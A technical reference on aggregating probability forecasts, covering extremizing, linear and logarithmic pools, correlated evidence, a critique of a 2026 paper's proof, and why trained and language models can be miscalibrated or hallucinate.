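Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) began *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* with the finding that extremizing improved the Brier scores of averaged forecasts of international events. They extremize an average p by replacing it with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which multiplies its log-odds by a. For example, a = 2 turns 2/3 into 4/5.

Their first explanation was random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Half the forecasters report odds three times too high, 27 to 1, and the other half report odds three times too low, 3 to 1. Their probabilities are 96% and 75%, which average to 86%. The errors are the same size in log-odds, but at 90% an error downward changes the probability more than an error upward. Averaging the log-odds would give exactly 90%, and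 the median of a large group would also be unbiased if errors in each direction were equally common.

This explanation implies that medians shouldn't need extremizing. Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that they did, and proposed a second reason. Each forecaster knows that other people have relevant information, and so gives a more moderate probability than they would if their own evidence were all there was. In Baron and colleagues' model, the forecaster multiplies the log-odds by some number c below 1. Every forecaster does this, so the median and the average log-odds are also too moderate, and multiplying them by 1/c corrects them.

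They stress that this moderation need not be a bias and may well improve the individual's calibration. The group has more information than any of its members. This second reason is essentially the one behind the theorem. The first reason is different, because forecasters whose reports are very noisy are often individually overconfident, and averaging their reports partly cancels the noise.

In principle, fitting one factor to the median and another to the mean can separate the two reasons. The factor for the median reflects only the moderation, while the difference between the two factors reflects random error. The model also predicts less moderation among experts, who believe they are missing less information. This matters for pooled copies of a single language model, since copies with the same training and prompt have little private information to pool.

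Baron and colleagues also report later cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. The formula also pushes every forecast away from 50%, which is the right direction only if the base rate is 50%. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be above 30%. With a factor of 2.5, which Baron and colleagues use to illustrate their formula, 30% becomes 11%. Applying the same factor to the forecast's distance from the base rate in log-odds gives 49%.

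### When the forecasters are overconfident to begin with

An obvious objection is that the theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, while real ones are often overconfident. The proof is easy to adapt. Suppose k forecasts all have variance v, every two have correlation r, and regressing the outcome on any one of them gives a slope of b on the probability scale. The covariance of the outcome with each forecast is bv, so its covariance with their equally weighted average is also bv. The variance of the average is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Dividing the first by the second gives

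slope of the average = b × k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula and the table below are this reference's own arithmetic, not a published result.

| Individual slope b | Number of forecasts k | Correlation r | Slope of the average | The average is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | still overconfident |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.05 | slightly underconfident |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.17 | underconfident |
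| 0.7 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | still overconfident |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.76 | still overconfident |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.09 | underconfident |

If the individual slope b is positive and the forecasts are not perfectly correlated, averaging raises the slope. Averaging therefore never creates overconfidence, but it can leave much of the original overconfidence in place. As the number of forecasts grows, the slope approaches b/r, where r is the correlation between forecasts. An average of overconfident forecasts can therefore become underconfident only if r is lower than b. For b = 0.7 and r = 0.9, the limit is 0.78, so the average stays overconfident however many forecasts it includes.

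Correlations between machine-learning models can be higher still. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five classifiers on three datasets, giving each classifier a different 60% of the features. The average correlation between their predictions was 0.96 to 0.98. At a correlation of 0.97, averaging five equally variable forecasts raises the slope by only about 2%, so it would barely reduce any overconfidence the models had. The objection is therefore a good one for similar models, but much weaker for people or models with substantially different information.

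The formula assumes that forecasts have equal variances and slopes, which is rarely true in a real pool. A single slope can also hide errors in different directions at different probabilities, as in the example with four situations.

### A better score with worse calibration

People often average forecasts because it improves their scores, even if it makes calibrated forecasts uncalibrated. The Brier score and the log loss are both convex in the forecast probability, whether or not the event happens, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the individual losses.

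Krüger shows that, for the Brier score and a wider family of rules, the average forecast improves on the mean score of the individual forecasts by exactly the disagreement between them. For example, forecasts of 30% and 80% average 55%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.265, and the average forecast scores 0.2025. If it does not happen, the mean is 0.365 and the average forecast scores 0.3025. The improvement is 0.0625 in both cases, which is a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts.

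The log loss is outside that family, and the linear pool's improvement on the mean log loss depends on the outcome. It is 0.116 nats if the event happens and 0.185 if it does not. The logarithmic pool, which gives 57%, improves on the mean by 0.146 nats in either case. Krüger credits Neyman and Roughgarden with the general result that each proper rule has a matching pool that gives the same improvement whatever the outcome. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the log loss.

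In the rain example, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.16, while their average scores 0.131. The average is therefore better than either calibrated forecast, even though it is uncalibrated. Replacing its values with the frequencies in the table, 94%, 50% and 6%, would lower the score further, to 0.118. Averaging gives most of the benefit of combining the two forecasters, but a user who takes the average's 80% literally would underestimate the chance of rain, which is 94%.

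Convexity guarantees that the average does at least as well as a typical member, but it does not guarantee that the average beats the best one. In practice, the average still performs well. In their review, Wang and colleagues describe an early forecasting competition with 1,001 time series, in which the simple average outperformed the individual models. In the more recent M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series. These results concern the accuracy of single-number forecasts, so they are not evidence that averaged probabilities are calibrated.

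### A claim that truthful reports bias the average downwards

Wang's 2026 paper, by contrast, claims that when calibrated forecasters have positively correlated beliefs, the reports that minimize their Brier scores are systematically too low for events with a base rate below 50%. Wang reports that in a simulation with five forecasters, a correlation of 0.5 and a base rate of 30%, the share of events the average misses rises from 2.8% to 20.3%, with a mean bias of −0.375. If this were right, a strictly proper score would bias the combined forecast, although not exactly toward overconfidence.

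The argument fails because it starts from assumptions that are inconsistent when forecasters' beliefs differ. Wang defines each belief bᵢ as the true probability of the event given that forecaster's information, which makes it calibrated. Wang also assumes that the true probability given everyone's beliefs is their average, which would make the average calibrated too. By Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, the beliefs and their average can both be calibrated only if all the beliefs are identical. Under Wang's definition, the best report is bᵢ.

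If we drop the assumption of calibration but keep the one about the average, the beliefs are overconfident, and a forecaster who understands this should moderate them. With two forecasters, the best report is halfway between b₁ and the expected value of b₂ given b₁. The adjustment is therefore ½(b₁ − E[b₂ | b₁]), as Wang correctly derives in the appendix. It lowers high beliefs and raises low ones, and its mean is zero because the two beliefs have the same mean. If the beliefs predict each other linearly, then in the five-forecaster setting a belief of 50% becomes a report of 42%, and a belief of 10% becomes 18%. Positive correlation doesn't cause the adjustment, which is largest when the beliefs are uncorrelated and disappears when they are perfectly correlated.

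Wang derives the claim of systematic underreporting in the next step of the proof by replacing this varying adjustment with a constant reduction δ. The expected gain from reporting b − δ depends on the mean of b(1 − y) − (1 − b)y, where y is the outcome. This simplifies to b − y, which has a mean of zero. Wang makes an algebraic error and instead gets the mean of b minus twice the mean of b·y. With the correct expression, the expected gain is −δ², so any constant reduction worsens the expected score.

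The reported size of the bias doesn't fit the theory either. Wang's conjectured formula for larger groups predicts a reduction of about 0.027 in the simulated setting, not 0.375. If the truthful reports average 0.3, a mean reduction of 0.375 is impossible because probabilities cannot go below zero, though "bias" in the simulation may mean something other than the average difference. The simulation classifies an event as positive when the average exceeds 30%, which is also the base rate. Shifting every belief towards 30% by the same proportion would never move the average across that threshold, so it could not cause additional misses.

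Some of Wang's own results fit the standard theory more easily. When Wang checked incentives, no forecaster gained by misreporting its beliefs under the Brier score. On the three real datasets, the miss rate under the Brier scheme was within 0.2 percentage points of the rate under the scheme that Wang recommends, which rewards each model for its contribution to the group. In another comparison, a method that treats the models as independent evidence had a lower calibration error (0.130) than simple averaging (0.161). That would fit an average that is too cautious, although calibration error does not show whether forecasts are too cautious or too confident.

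Wang's main claim, that individually calibrated models can be collectively miscalibrated, is still true, but it follows from the 2010 theorem and holds without strategic behaviour. This miscalibration can lead to missed alarms. A city that closes a bridge whenever the average forecast chance of rain exceeds 90% would never close it in the rain example, although on a third of all days the chance of rain given both forecasts is 94%.

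## The view that combining forecasts counts shared evidence twice

An average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious, but a rule that corrects for this can easily overcorrect. Suppose ten forecasters read the same weather bulletin, and each correctly concludes that there is a 70% chance of rain. Both pools give 70%, which is right. Multiplying the odds, starting from an even chance, gives 99.98%. Although all ten forecasts were truthful and calibrated, the combined forecast implies that about one such day in 4,800 will be dry, when three in ten will be.

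No forecaster exaggerated here. The combination alone created the overconfidence, by treating one bulletin as ten.

### When multiplying the odds is exact

Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing some evidence are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens than if it does not. Let o₀ be the prior odds and Lᵢ the likelihood ratio of forecaster i's evidence. A forecaster who reports the correct probability given that evidence has odds of oᵢ = o₀Lᵢ. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the likelihood ratio of all of them together is the product of the Lᵢ. Replacing each Lᵢ with oᵢ/o₀ gives

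combined odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₖ/o₀)

If forecasters are calibrated and share a prior, one can work out the strength of each forecaster's evidence from their report. Multiplying those strengths is correct if the evidence is independent. In log-odds, this means starting from the prior and adding each forecaster's departure from it.

If ten forecasters who had seen no evidence each reported a 30% base rate, multiplying their raw odds instead would give a forecast of 0.02%. Tammet and colleagues simulated this error for two forecasters with independent evidence and a prior of 30%. It raised the log loss by 0.056 bits per forecast (a bit is 0.69 nats), about a sixth of the correct rule's improvement over always forecasting the base rate. By their own formula, the uncorrected forecasts are too low, since the missing correction would multiply the odds by 7/3, although they describe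 these forecasts as too high.

Independence is harder to check than the prior, and separate data do not guarantee it. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) consider experts who each look at a few past loans and forecast whether the next borrower will default. If every default rate seems equally likely at first, an expert who has seen d defaults in n loans should forecast (d + 1)/(n + 2), so an expert who has seen two defaults in two loans should forecast 75%.

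Suppose two experts have looked at different loans and both report a 75% chance that the next borrower will default. Together they have seen four defaults in four loans, so the right answer is 5/6, or 83%. Multiplying their odds gives 90%. With ten such experts, the right answer is 95%, and multiplying gives 99.998%. The experts have no loans in common, but each loan helps predict the next one only by giving information about an unknown default rate. That rate would remain uncertain even if we knew whether the next borrower defaulted, so one expert's loans would still help predict another's.

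Multiplying odds can also make the combined forecast too cautious, as it did for forecasters with separate evidence in the Gaussian pool of evidence described earlier.

### Correlated errors

Eric Neyman derives a rule for correlated evidence in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. In his model, each forecaster sees a signal that equals μ if the event happens and −μ if it does not, plus a normally distributed error with variance σ². A signal of size τ changes the log-odds by 2μτ/σ², so we can calculate each forecaster's signal from their report.

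If all k forecasters are equally good and every two errors have correlation ρ, only the average signal matters. Its error has a variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Putting this variance in place of σ² gives the change in log-odds that all the signals justify together:

combined log-odds = prior log-odds + (sum of the departures from the prior)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Neyman states the result for an even prior and for forecasters of any quality. Any other prior simply adds its own log-odds.

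A forecast of 70% is 0.85 above an even prior in log-odds, so three such forecasts total 2.54. At ρ = 0.5 the divisor is 2, so the combined log-odds are 1.27, or a probability of 78%.

| Correlation of errors ρ | Three forecasts of 70% | Ten forecasts of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

Multiplying the odds always gives the first row, and both pools always give the last. In this model, k forecasters are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of forecasters is equivalent to only two independent ones, so if they all say 70%, the answer is 84%.

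Multiplication therefore produces more overconfident forecasts in larger groups. At ρ = 0.5, multiplication's calibration slope on the log-odds scale is 0.5 for three forecasters and 0.18 for ten. The logarithmic pool produces underconfident forecasts, but its slope is only 1.5 for three forecasters and 1.8 for ten, and at this ρ it never exceeds 2.

The correlation ρ between forecasters' errors differs from the correlation r between the forecasts themselves, which determined the slope of an average in the previous section. Forecasts also correlate because they respond to the same outcome. Forecaster B and the second forecaster in the rain example had independent errors, so ρ was 0, but they agreed on 68% of days, so r was 0.36. Using 0.36 in place of ρ would combine two reports of 80% into a forecast of 88%, but it rains on 94% of those days.

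The gap between the two correlations is larger for skilled forecasters. If μ is three times σ, two forecasters' log-odds have a correlation of 0.9 even when their errors are independent. Estimating ρ therefore requires a record of outcomes as well as the forecasts, to check whether the forecasts are still correlated among the events that happened and among those that did not.

Lichtendahl and colleagues give each forecast a weight of the same form, 1/(1 + (k − 1)c), but their c is the correlation across all events between what the experts know. It applies to a scale other than log-odds, and substituting it for ρ would be a mistake.

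### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues measured how much log loss increases when reports are combined using the wrong rule. They used simulated worlds where they set how the reports and outcomes arise, so the right answer is known exactly and any extra loss comes from the rule. The table shows this extra loss in bits per forecast for three worlds with two reports each. The last column shows how much the right rule improves on always forecasting 50%.

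| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplying the odds | Gain of the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each describes one of two equally likely cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Calibrated, with independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Independent evidence, but log-odds twice too large | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

When the reports describe alternative cases, multiplying the odds does worse than ignoring the reports and saying 50%. Averaging never does that badly here, but it loses a fifth of the available gain when the evidence is independent. In that case, Tammet and colleagues calculate that after 100 rounds of betting at even odds, someone using the average would have about 1/478 of the wealth of someone using the right probabilities.

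The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss in these three worlds, 0.070 bits, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea how the reports arose. Another rule could do better in a different set of worlds.

Real forecasters usually share part of their evidence, and no fixed adjustment handles that well. In another of the simulations, both forecasters see one common observation that is right 80% of the time, and each also sees a private one that is right 75% of the time. The table shows what happens when the common observation points to rain. (The other three patterns are mirror images.)

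| Private observations | Reports | Logarithmic pool | Multiplying the odds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to rain | 92%, 92% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| One each way | 92%, 57% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Both point to dry weather | 57%, 57% | 57% | 64% | 31% |

In the last row, both forecasters lean towards rain, but the right answer leans against it. The shared observation points towards rain and slightly outweighs either private observation, but the two private observations together outweigh it. Each forecaster leans towards rain because they know only their own private observation.

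Tammet and colleagues tried multiplying the sum of the two log-odds by various constants. The best constant, 0.6, was close to the logarithmic pool's 0.5 and still lost 0.044 bits. By the same calculation, the logarithmic pool loses 0.049 bits and multiplying the odds loses 0.127. Doing better requires knowing which evidence the forecasters share, which a list of probabilities doesn't show.

Counting correct yes/no answers will not reveal any of this. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two forecasts, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the product of the odds all exceed 50% exactly when the forecasts add up to more than 100%. For the product, the condition is p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of both sides, which leaves the condition unchanged. The three rules therefore have identical accuracy at a threshold of one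 half, however overconfident one of them may be.

The differences appear at other thresholds. If having a human review an AI system's answer costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty one, it is worth reviewing any answer with more than a 20% chance of being faulty. In the world with independent evidence, averaging raised the avoidable cost per answer from 0.165 to 0.182, with the cost of releasing a faulty answer set to 1. When a review cost half as much as a faulty release, the rules had the same avoidable cost to four decimal places.

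With three or more forecasts, the linear pool can fall on the opposite side of 50% from both the logarithmic pool and the result of multiplying the odds. For forecasts of 1%, 80% and 80%, the linear pool gives 54%, the logarithmic pool gives 35%, and multiplying the odds gives 14%. If the prior is even, the last two are always on the same side of 50%, because one averages the forecasts' log-odds and the other adds them.

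### When to anti-extremize

Lichtendahl and colleagues ask when the best combined forecast lies closer to the base rate than the average does. They distinguish three kinds of information: the prior, which everyone knows; each expert's private information; and information that all the experts share but the person combining their forecasts lacks. Every report gives some weight to the prior, so an average gives it too much, which is a reason to extremize. The average also counts the shared information more than once, which is a reason to extremize less or even to anti-extremize.

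Both effects appear in the loan example. Suppose one expert reports 75% and the other 50%, for an average of 62.5%. If they saw four different loans, three defaulted and the right answer is 4/6, or 67%, so the average needs extremizing. Now suppose each expert saw one private loan and one that both of them saw. The first expert saw two defaults, so the shared loan must have defaulted, and the second expert's private loan did not. With two defaults in three loans, the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. The average now needs anti-extremizing because the shared default pushed up both reports.

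Anti-extremizing can be right even without shared information. In another of their models, a new product has a 19% chance of making a profit in its first year. If two experts with separate evidence report 36% and 11%, the average is 23.5%, but the right answer is 21.9%. The average is too high because the probability scale compresses differences near zero, which understates the second expert's pessimism. The logarithmic pool gives 20.8%, which needs extremizing to reach 21.9%. Advice to extremize or anti-extremize is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting pool.

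In Neyman's model, the logarithmic pool never needs anti-extremizing if the forecasters are calibrated and equally good and ρ is between 0 and 1, but it may if they differ in quality. Suppose two calibrated forecasters both say 70%, the first has a signal twice as strong relative to its noise as the second, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With an even prior, his general formula gives a combined forecast of 50%. The weaker forecaster rarely has enough evidence to say 70%, so its signal likely contains a large positive error. Since the errors are correlated, the better forecaster's signal is probably inflated too.

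The remaining reason to anti-extremize is individual overconfidence. If every forecaster's departure from the prior is g times too large in log-odds, the right factor to apply to the logarithmic pool is

k/(g(1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For three forecasters with ρ = 0.5, the factor falls below 1 when g exceeds 1.5. For ten forecasters with ρ = 0.9, it falls below 1 when g exceeds 1.1. A large pool of very similar models could therefore need anti-extremizing even if each model is only slightly overconfident, while models with varied evidence can be much more overconfident before their pool needs it.

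### Does the log loss require a more confident pool?

Each proper scoring rule has a matching pool. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, derive it from how much a forecaster's score depends on the outcome. For a report of q on a yes/no event, the Brier scores for the two outcomes differ by 2q − 1, and the log losses differ by ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the report. The matching pool gives the forecast whose difference equals the weighted average of the experts' differences. Averaging 2q − 1 gives the linear pool, while averaging the log-odds gives the logarithmic pool.

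They justify the match with a subcontracting example. Someone who will be paid for a forecast according to a proper score hires experts and promises each one a share of what that expert's own forecast would have earned under the same score. The matching pool maximizes this person's profit under the worst outcome. Equivalently, it gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking one of the experts at random.

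That guarantee compares the pool with the experts, not with the best use of their evidence, so the pooled probability can still be wrong. The guarantee holds however much evidence the experts share. For three forecasts of 70%, the matching pool stays at 70% and the guaranteed improvement is zero. A forecast of 92.7% would score 0.28 nats better than the experts on a wet day and 1.41 nats worse on a dry one, so it guarantees no improvement. But if the evidence is independent and the prior is even, 92.7% is the right forecast, and staying at 70% raises the expected log loss by 0.16 nats.

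Tammet and colleagues point out that the best forecast is the same under every strictly proper score, so choosing the log loss does not commit anyone to the logarithmic pool or to a more confident forecast. In their world of alternative cases, for example, the linear pool has the lowest log loss.

The logarithmic pool does give more weight to forecasts near 0 and 1. In Neyman's example, one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 3%. He finds the lower figure more sensible because a calibrated expert needs strong evidence to say 0.1%, while a report of 50% is no evidence either way.

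This argument assumes an even prior. Suppose instead that the base rate is 0.1%, the first expert has learned nothing, and the second has found evidence strong enough to raise the probability to 50%. The right answer is then 50%, and the logarithmic pool is further from it than the linear pool is. For two equally weighted forecasts, the logarithmic pool is never closer to 50% than the linear pool, but it can easily be closer to the base rate. This makes it less confident in the sense that matters for calibration.

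The scoring rule can, however, affect whether a set of forecasts counts as overconfident. Neyman offers two definitions that depend on the score. Forecasters are overconfident under the first if they expect a better total score than they get. They are overconfident under the second if they would have scored better by shrinking all of their forecasts by the same proportion, on the scale that matches the score. This means moving each probability part of the way to 50% for the Brier score, and multiplying each log-odds by a constant below 1 for the log loss. Neyman proves that the two definitions agree for a given score under mild conditions, which both of these scores meet.

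The same forecaster can still count as underconfident under one score and overconfident under another. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all events a 99% chance and the rest a 60% chance, and these happen 95% and 85% of the time. The average Brier score is 0.120, lower than the 0.125 the forecaster expects, which counts as underconfident. The average log loss is 0.41, higher than the expected 0.36, which counts as overconfident. The log loss gives more weight to the small exaggeration at 99% than to the large understatement at 60%.

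Both definitions measure confidence from 50%, so for rare events they can disagree with a definition that measures it from the base rate. With an even prior, they agree. In that case, three forecasts of 70% with ρ = 0.5 warrant 78%. Someone who multiplies the odds of the three forecasts and announces 92.7% expects a log loss of 0.26 nats but gets 0.63 on average. Halving the log-odds of the announced forecast gives the warranted 78%.

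## The view that trained models are overconfident before any pooling

A pooled prediction can also be too extreme because every forecaster is overconfident, even if the pooling rule suits their evidence. The fourth view holds that trained models are overconfident in this way. This can happen even though cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence, because developers can only minimize the loss on the examples they have.

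### Fitting a small sample

Suppose a coin lands heads on its only toss. A forecast of q for heads has a log loss of −ln q, which is lowest at q = 100%. With more tosses, the observed frequency of heads is the forecast with the lowest average loss. This follows from the log loss being proper, with the sample's frequencies in place of the true probabilities.

Observed frequencies are too extreme when used as forecasts. Suppose many coins have chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is tossed once. The coins that landed heads get a forecast of 100%, but by the formula from the loan example, they will land heads on only 2/3 of their next tosses. The others get a forecast of 0% but will land heads on 1/3 of theirs. The calibration slope is therefore 1/3 on the probability scale. With n tosses per coin, it is n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 for ten tosses and 0.98 for a hundred.

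Someone who trusts the fitted frequencies also expects too low a loss. Let p be the true probabilities of K outcomes and p̂ their frequencies in a sample of n. The expected loss according to p̂ is its entropy, H(p̂). On the same sample, the true probabilities have an average loss of H(p̂) plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p̂ and p. Averaged over many samples, that loss is H(p), so H(p̂) falls short of H(p) by the average divergence. For large n, 2n times the divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of K − 1. This gives

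average H(p̂) ≈ H(p) − (K − 1)/(2n)

For a fair coin tossed ten times, the formula gives 0.643 nats. The exact average is 0.640, and the true entropy is 0.693.

The approximation applies only when each outcome is expected to occur several times, so it does not apply to most contexts in a body of text, many of which occur only once. A table of frequencies would give a probability of 100% to whatever word followed a context that occurred once. Language models can do better because they use the same parameters for every context.

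### When a line separates the data

A model with shared parameters can still become overconfident if it has too many of them for the data. For example, suppose a logistic regression has one weight w, gives an event log-odds of wx, and is trained on two cases. The event happened at x = 1 and did not happen at x = −1. The average training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), which keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight minimizes it. The table shows how the forecasts change as w grows if the true chance is 80% at x = 1 and 20% at x = −1.

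| Weight w | Forecast at x = 1 | Training loss | Expected loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 2.00 |

The sample is not unusual, since drawing one case at each value of x would give this result 64% of the time.

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem when a model has more weights than cases and some combination of the inputs separates the two outcomes perfectly. The training algorithm then increases the weights without limit, and the forecasts approach 0 and 1. Such forecasts are overconfident unless the outcomes really are almost certain. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights limits the overconfidence.

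### A correct model with plenty of data

For their main result, Bai and colleagues generated outcomes from a logistic model with normally distributed inputs and fitted a model of exactly the same form, with far more cases than coefficients. They proved that the fitted model is still overconfident at every probability other than 50%. When the number of coefficients d and the number of cases n are both large, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of cases roughly halves it. They illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 cases and 100 coefficients.

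Overconfidence comes from error in the fitted coefficients, which makes forecasts vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes. Suppose the vector of true coefficients has length 2, and the fitted vector is the true one plus an error of length 0.5 at right angles to it. By the formula in their proof, events that the fitted model gives a 90% probability then happen about 88% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also constructed a different link between inputs and probabilities for which the fitted model is underconfident at some confidence levels. When the number of coefficients stays fixed as the data grow, the usual statistical theory implies that errors in either direction are about equally common. So fitting by a proper loss produces overconfidence in one of the most common models, even when that model is correct, but not in every case.

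### From image classifiers to language models

Much of the worry about overconfident networks goes back to tests of image classifiers by Guo and colleagues in 2017. In an example that Bai and colleagues cite, a network sorting small photographs into 100 categories had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, even when they were more accurate.

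Those results do not hold for neural networks in general. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, cite earlier work that found much smaller networks well calibrated, and later work that found the same for newer image classifiers and language models. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three language tasks. Without any correction, both were calibrated on data similar to their training data. On less familiar data, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baseline models.

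Błasiok and colleagues think the amount of data explains much of the change. Developers trained the 2017 generation on small datasets until the networks fitted every example, so the training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Newer models learn from such large datasets that the two losses are nearly equal. Many language models see most of their training text only once, so they make most of their training predictions on text they have not yet fitted.

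### When no adjustment lowers the loss

A model can be calibrated without having the lowest possible loss, as forecaster A's constant 50% in the rain table showed. Błasiok and colleagues point out that A, like any other calibrated forecaster, cannot lower its expected loss by adjusting its forecasts without using other information. If a model is miscalibrated, replacing each forecast with how often the event happens when the model gives that forecast lowers any strictly proper loss. This replacement doesn't change a calibrated model's forecasts, because they already equal those frequencies.

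No real model is perfectly calibrated, so they also prove a version for near-calibration that considers only gradual adjustments. An adjustment changes a forecast v to v + η(v), where η(v) may not change faster than v does. Let G be the largest reduction in the Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve, and let S be the largest average of (y − v)η(v), where y is the outcome and η stays between −1 and 1. S is a measure of calibration error, and the theorem is

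S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

An adjustment lowers the Brier score by the average of 2(y − v)η(v) − η(v)², which is at most 2S, and this proves the upper bound. The lower bound holds because multiplying the η that attains S by S gives an adjustment that lowers the score by at least 2S² − S² = S². For the overconfident forecaster C, who reports 95% and 5% when 80% and 20% would be right, S is 0.0675, so the bounds are 0.005 and 0.135, and G is 0.0225. A similar theorem holds for cross-entropy, with adjustments to the log-odds.

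Training can fail to meet this condition if the model cannot make the adjustment. In one of their examples, the event happens in half of all cases. When it happens, the input x is spread evenly between −1 and 3, and when it does not, between −3 and 1. The true chance is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve to these steps. The best-fitting curve gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true chance is 50%, and 83% at x = 1.1, where it is 100%. Even unlimited data would not correct this. Adjusting the forecasts would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce the adjusted curve.

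A deep network can represent the adjustment with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that developers of the best models would make such an easy improvement, and that the training algorithm would probably find it anyway. They present this as a plausible intuition, but they do prove that a model is nearly calibrated if training finds the minimum of the Brier score plus a complexity penalty and an adjustment adds little to that penalty. If an adjustment adds at most λ to the penalty, then S is at most √λ.

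A flexible model trained close to the minimum loss on enough data should therefore be calibrated on data of the same kind. It can still be overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another if the errors cancel across its training text. This argument does not cover later training with a different objective.

### Three measures of a language model's confidence

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they minimize cross-entropy on a large body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

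There are also several ways to measure a model's confidence. One can look at the probability it gives to a token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, count how many sampled answers to the same question agree, or ask the model to state a probability in words. Only the token probabilities enter the pretraining loss directly. When a model writes "I am 90% sure", cross-entropy has trained it to predict how often people write that phrase in that context, rather than how often they are right.

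The best-known comparison of models before and after post-training comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint its charts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The base model's token probabilities for answers A to D on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and those of the model after reinforcement learning were less so. Token probabilities are not always well calibrated before post-training, and post-training does not always ruin their calibration. Models of the same period also differed widely. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

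### False statements from a calibrated model

A base model can make many false statements without being overconfident. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities correctly reflect its lack of information. But if the model then has to write a date, it picks one at random and states it with no sign of doubt, and the date is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their paper's authors, and to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A reader who saw only one answer would have had no warning that it was a guess, but the disagreement among the three is a good sign that it was.

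Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind are unavoidable for a calibrated base model. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of classifying statements as true or false. For a model trained on error-free text,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers/wrong answers) − δ

For birthdays, the middle ratio is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, though it is slightly larger if "I don't know" also counts as valid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is calculated over all statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and it equals the difference between their total probability in the model and in the training distribution. If the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would lower the cross-entropy. Pretraining should therefore make δ small,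 by the same reasoning as in Błasiok and colleagues' work.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share estimates the chance that the next fact is one the text never mentioned, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

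A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but it would no longer match the text it learned from. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already described post-training as a way to reduce false statements that also makes the model somewhat less calibrated. A model can therefore become less calibrated without becoming more overconfident, depending largely on what post-training rewards.

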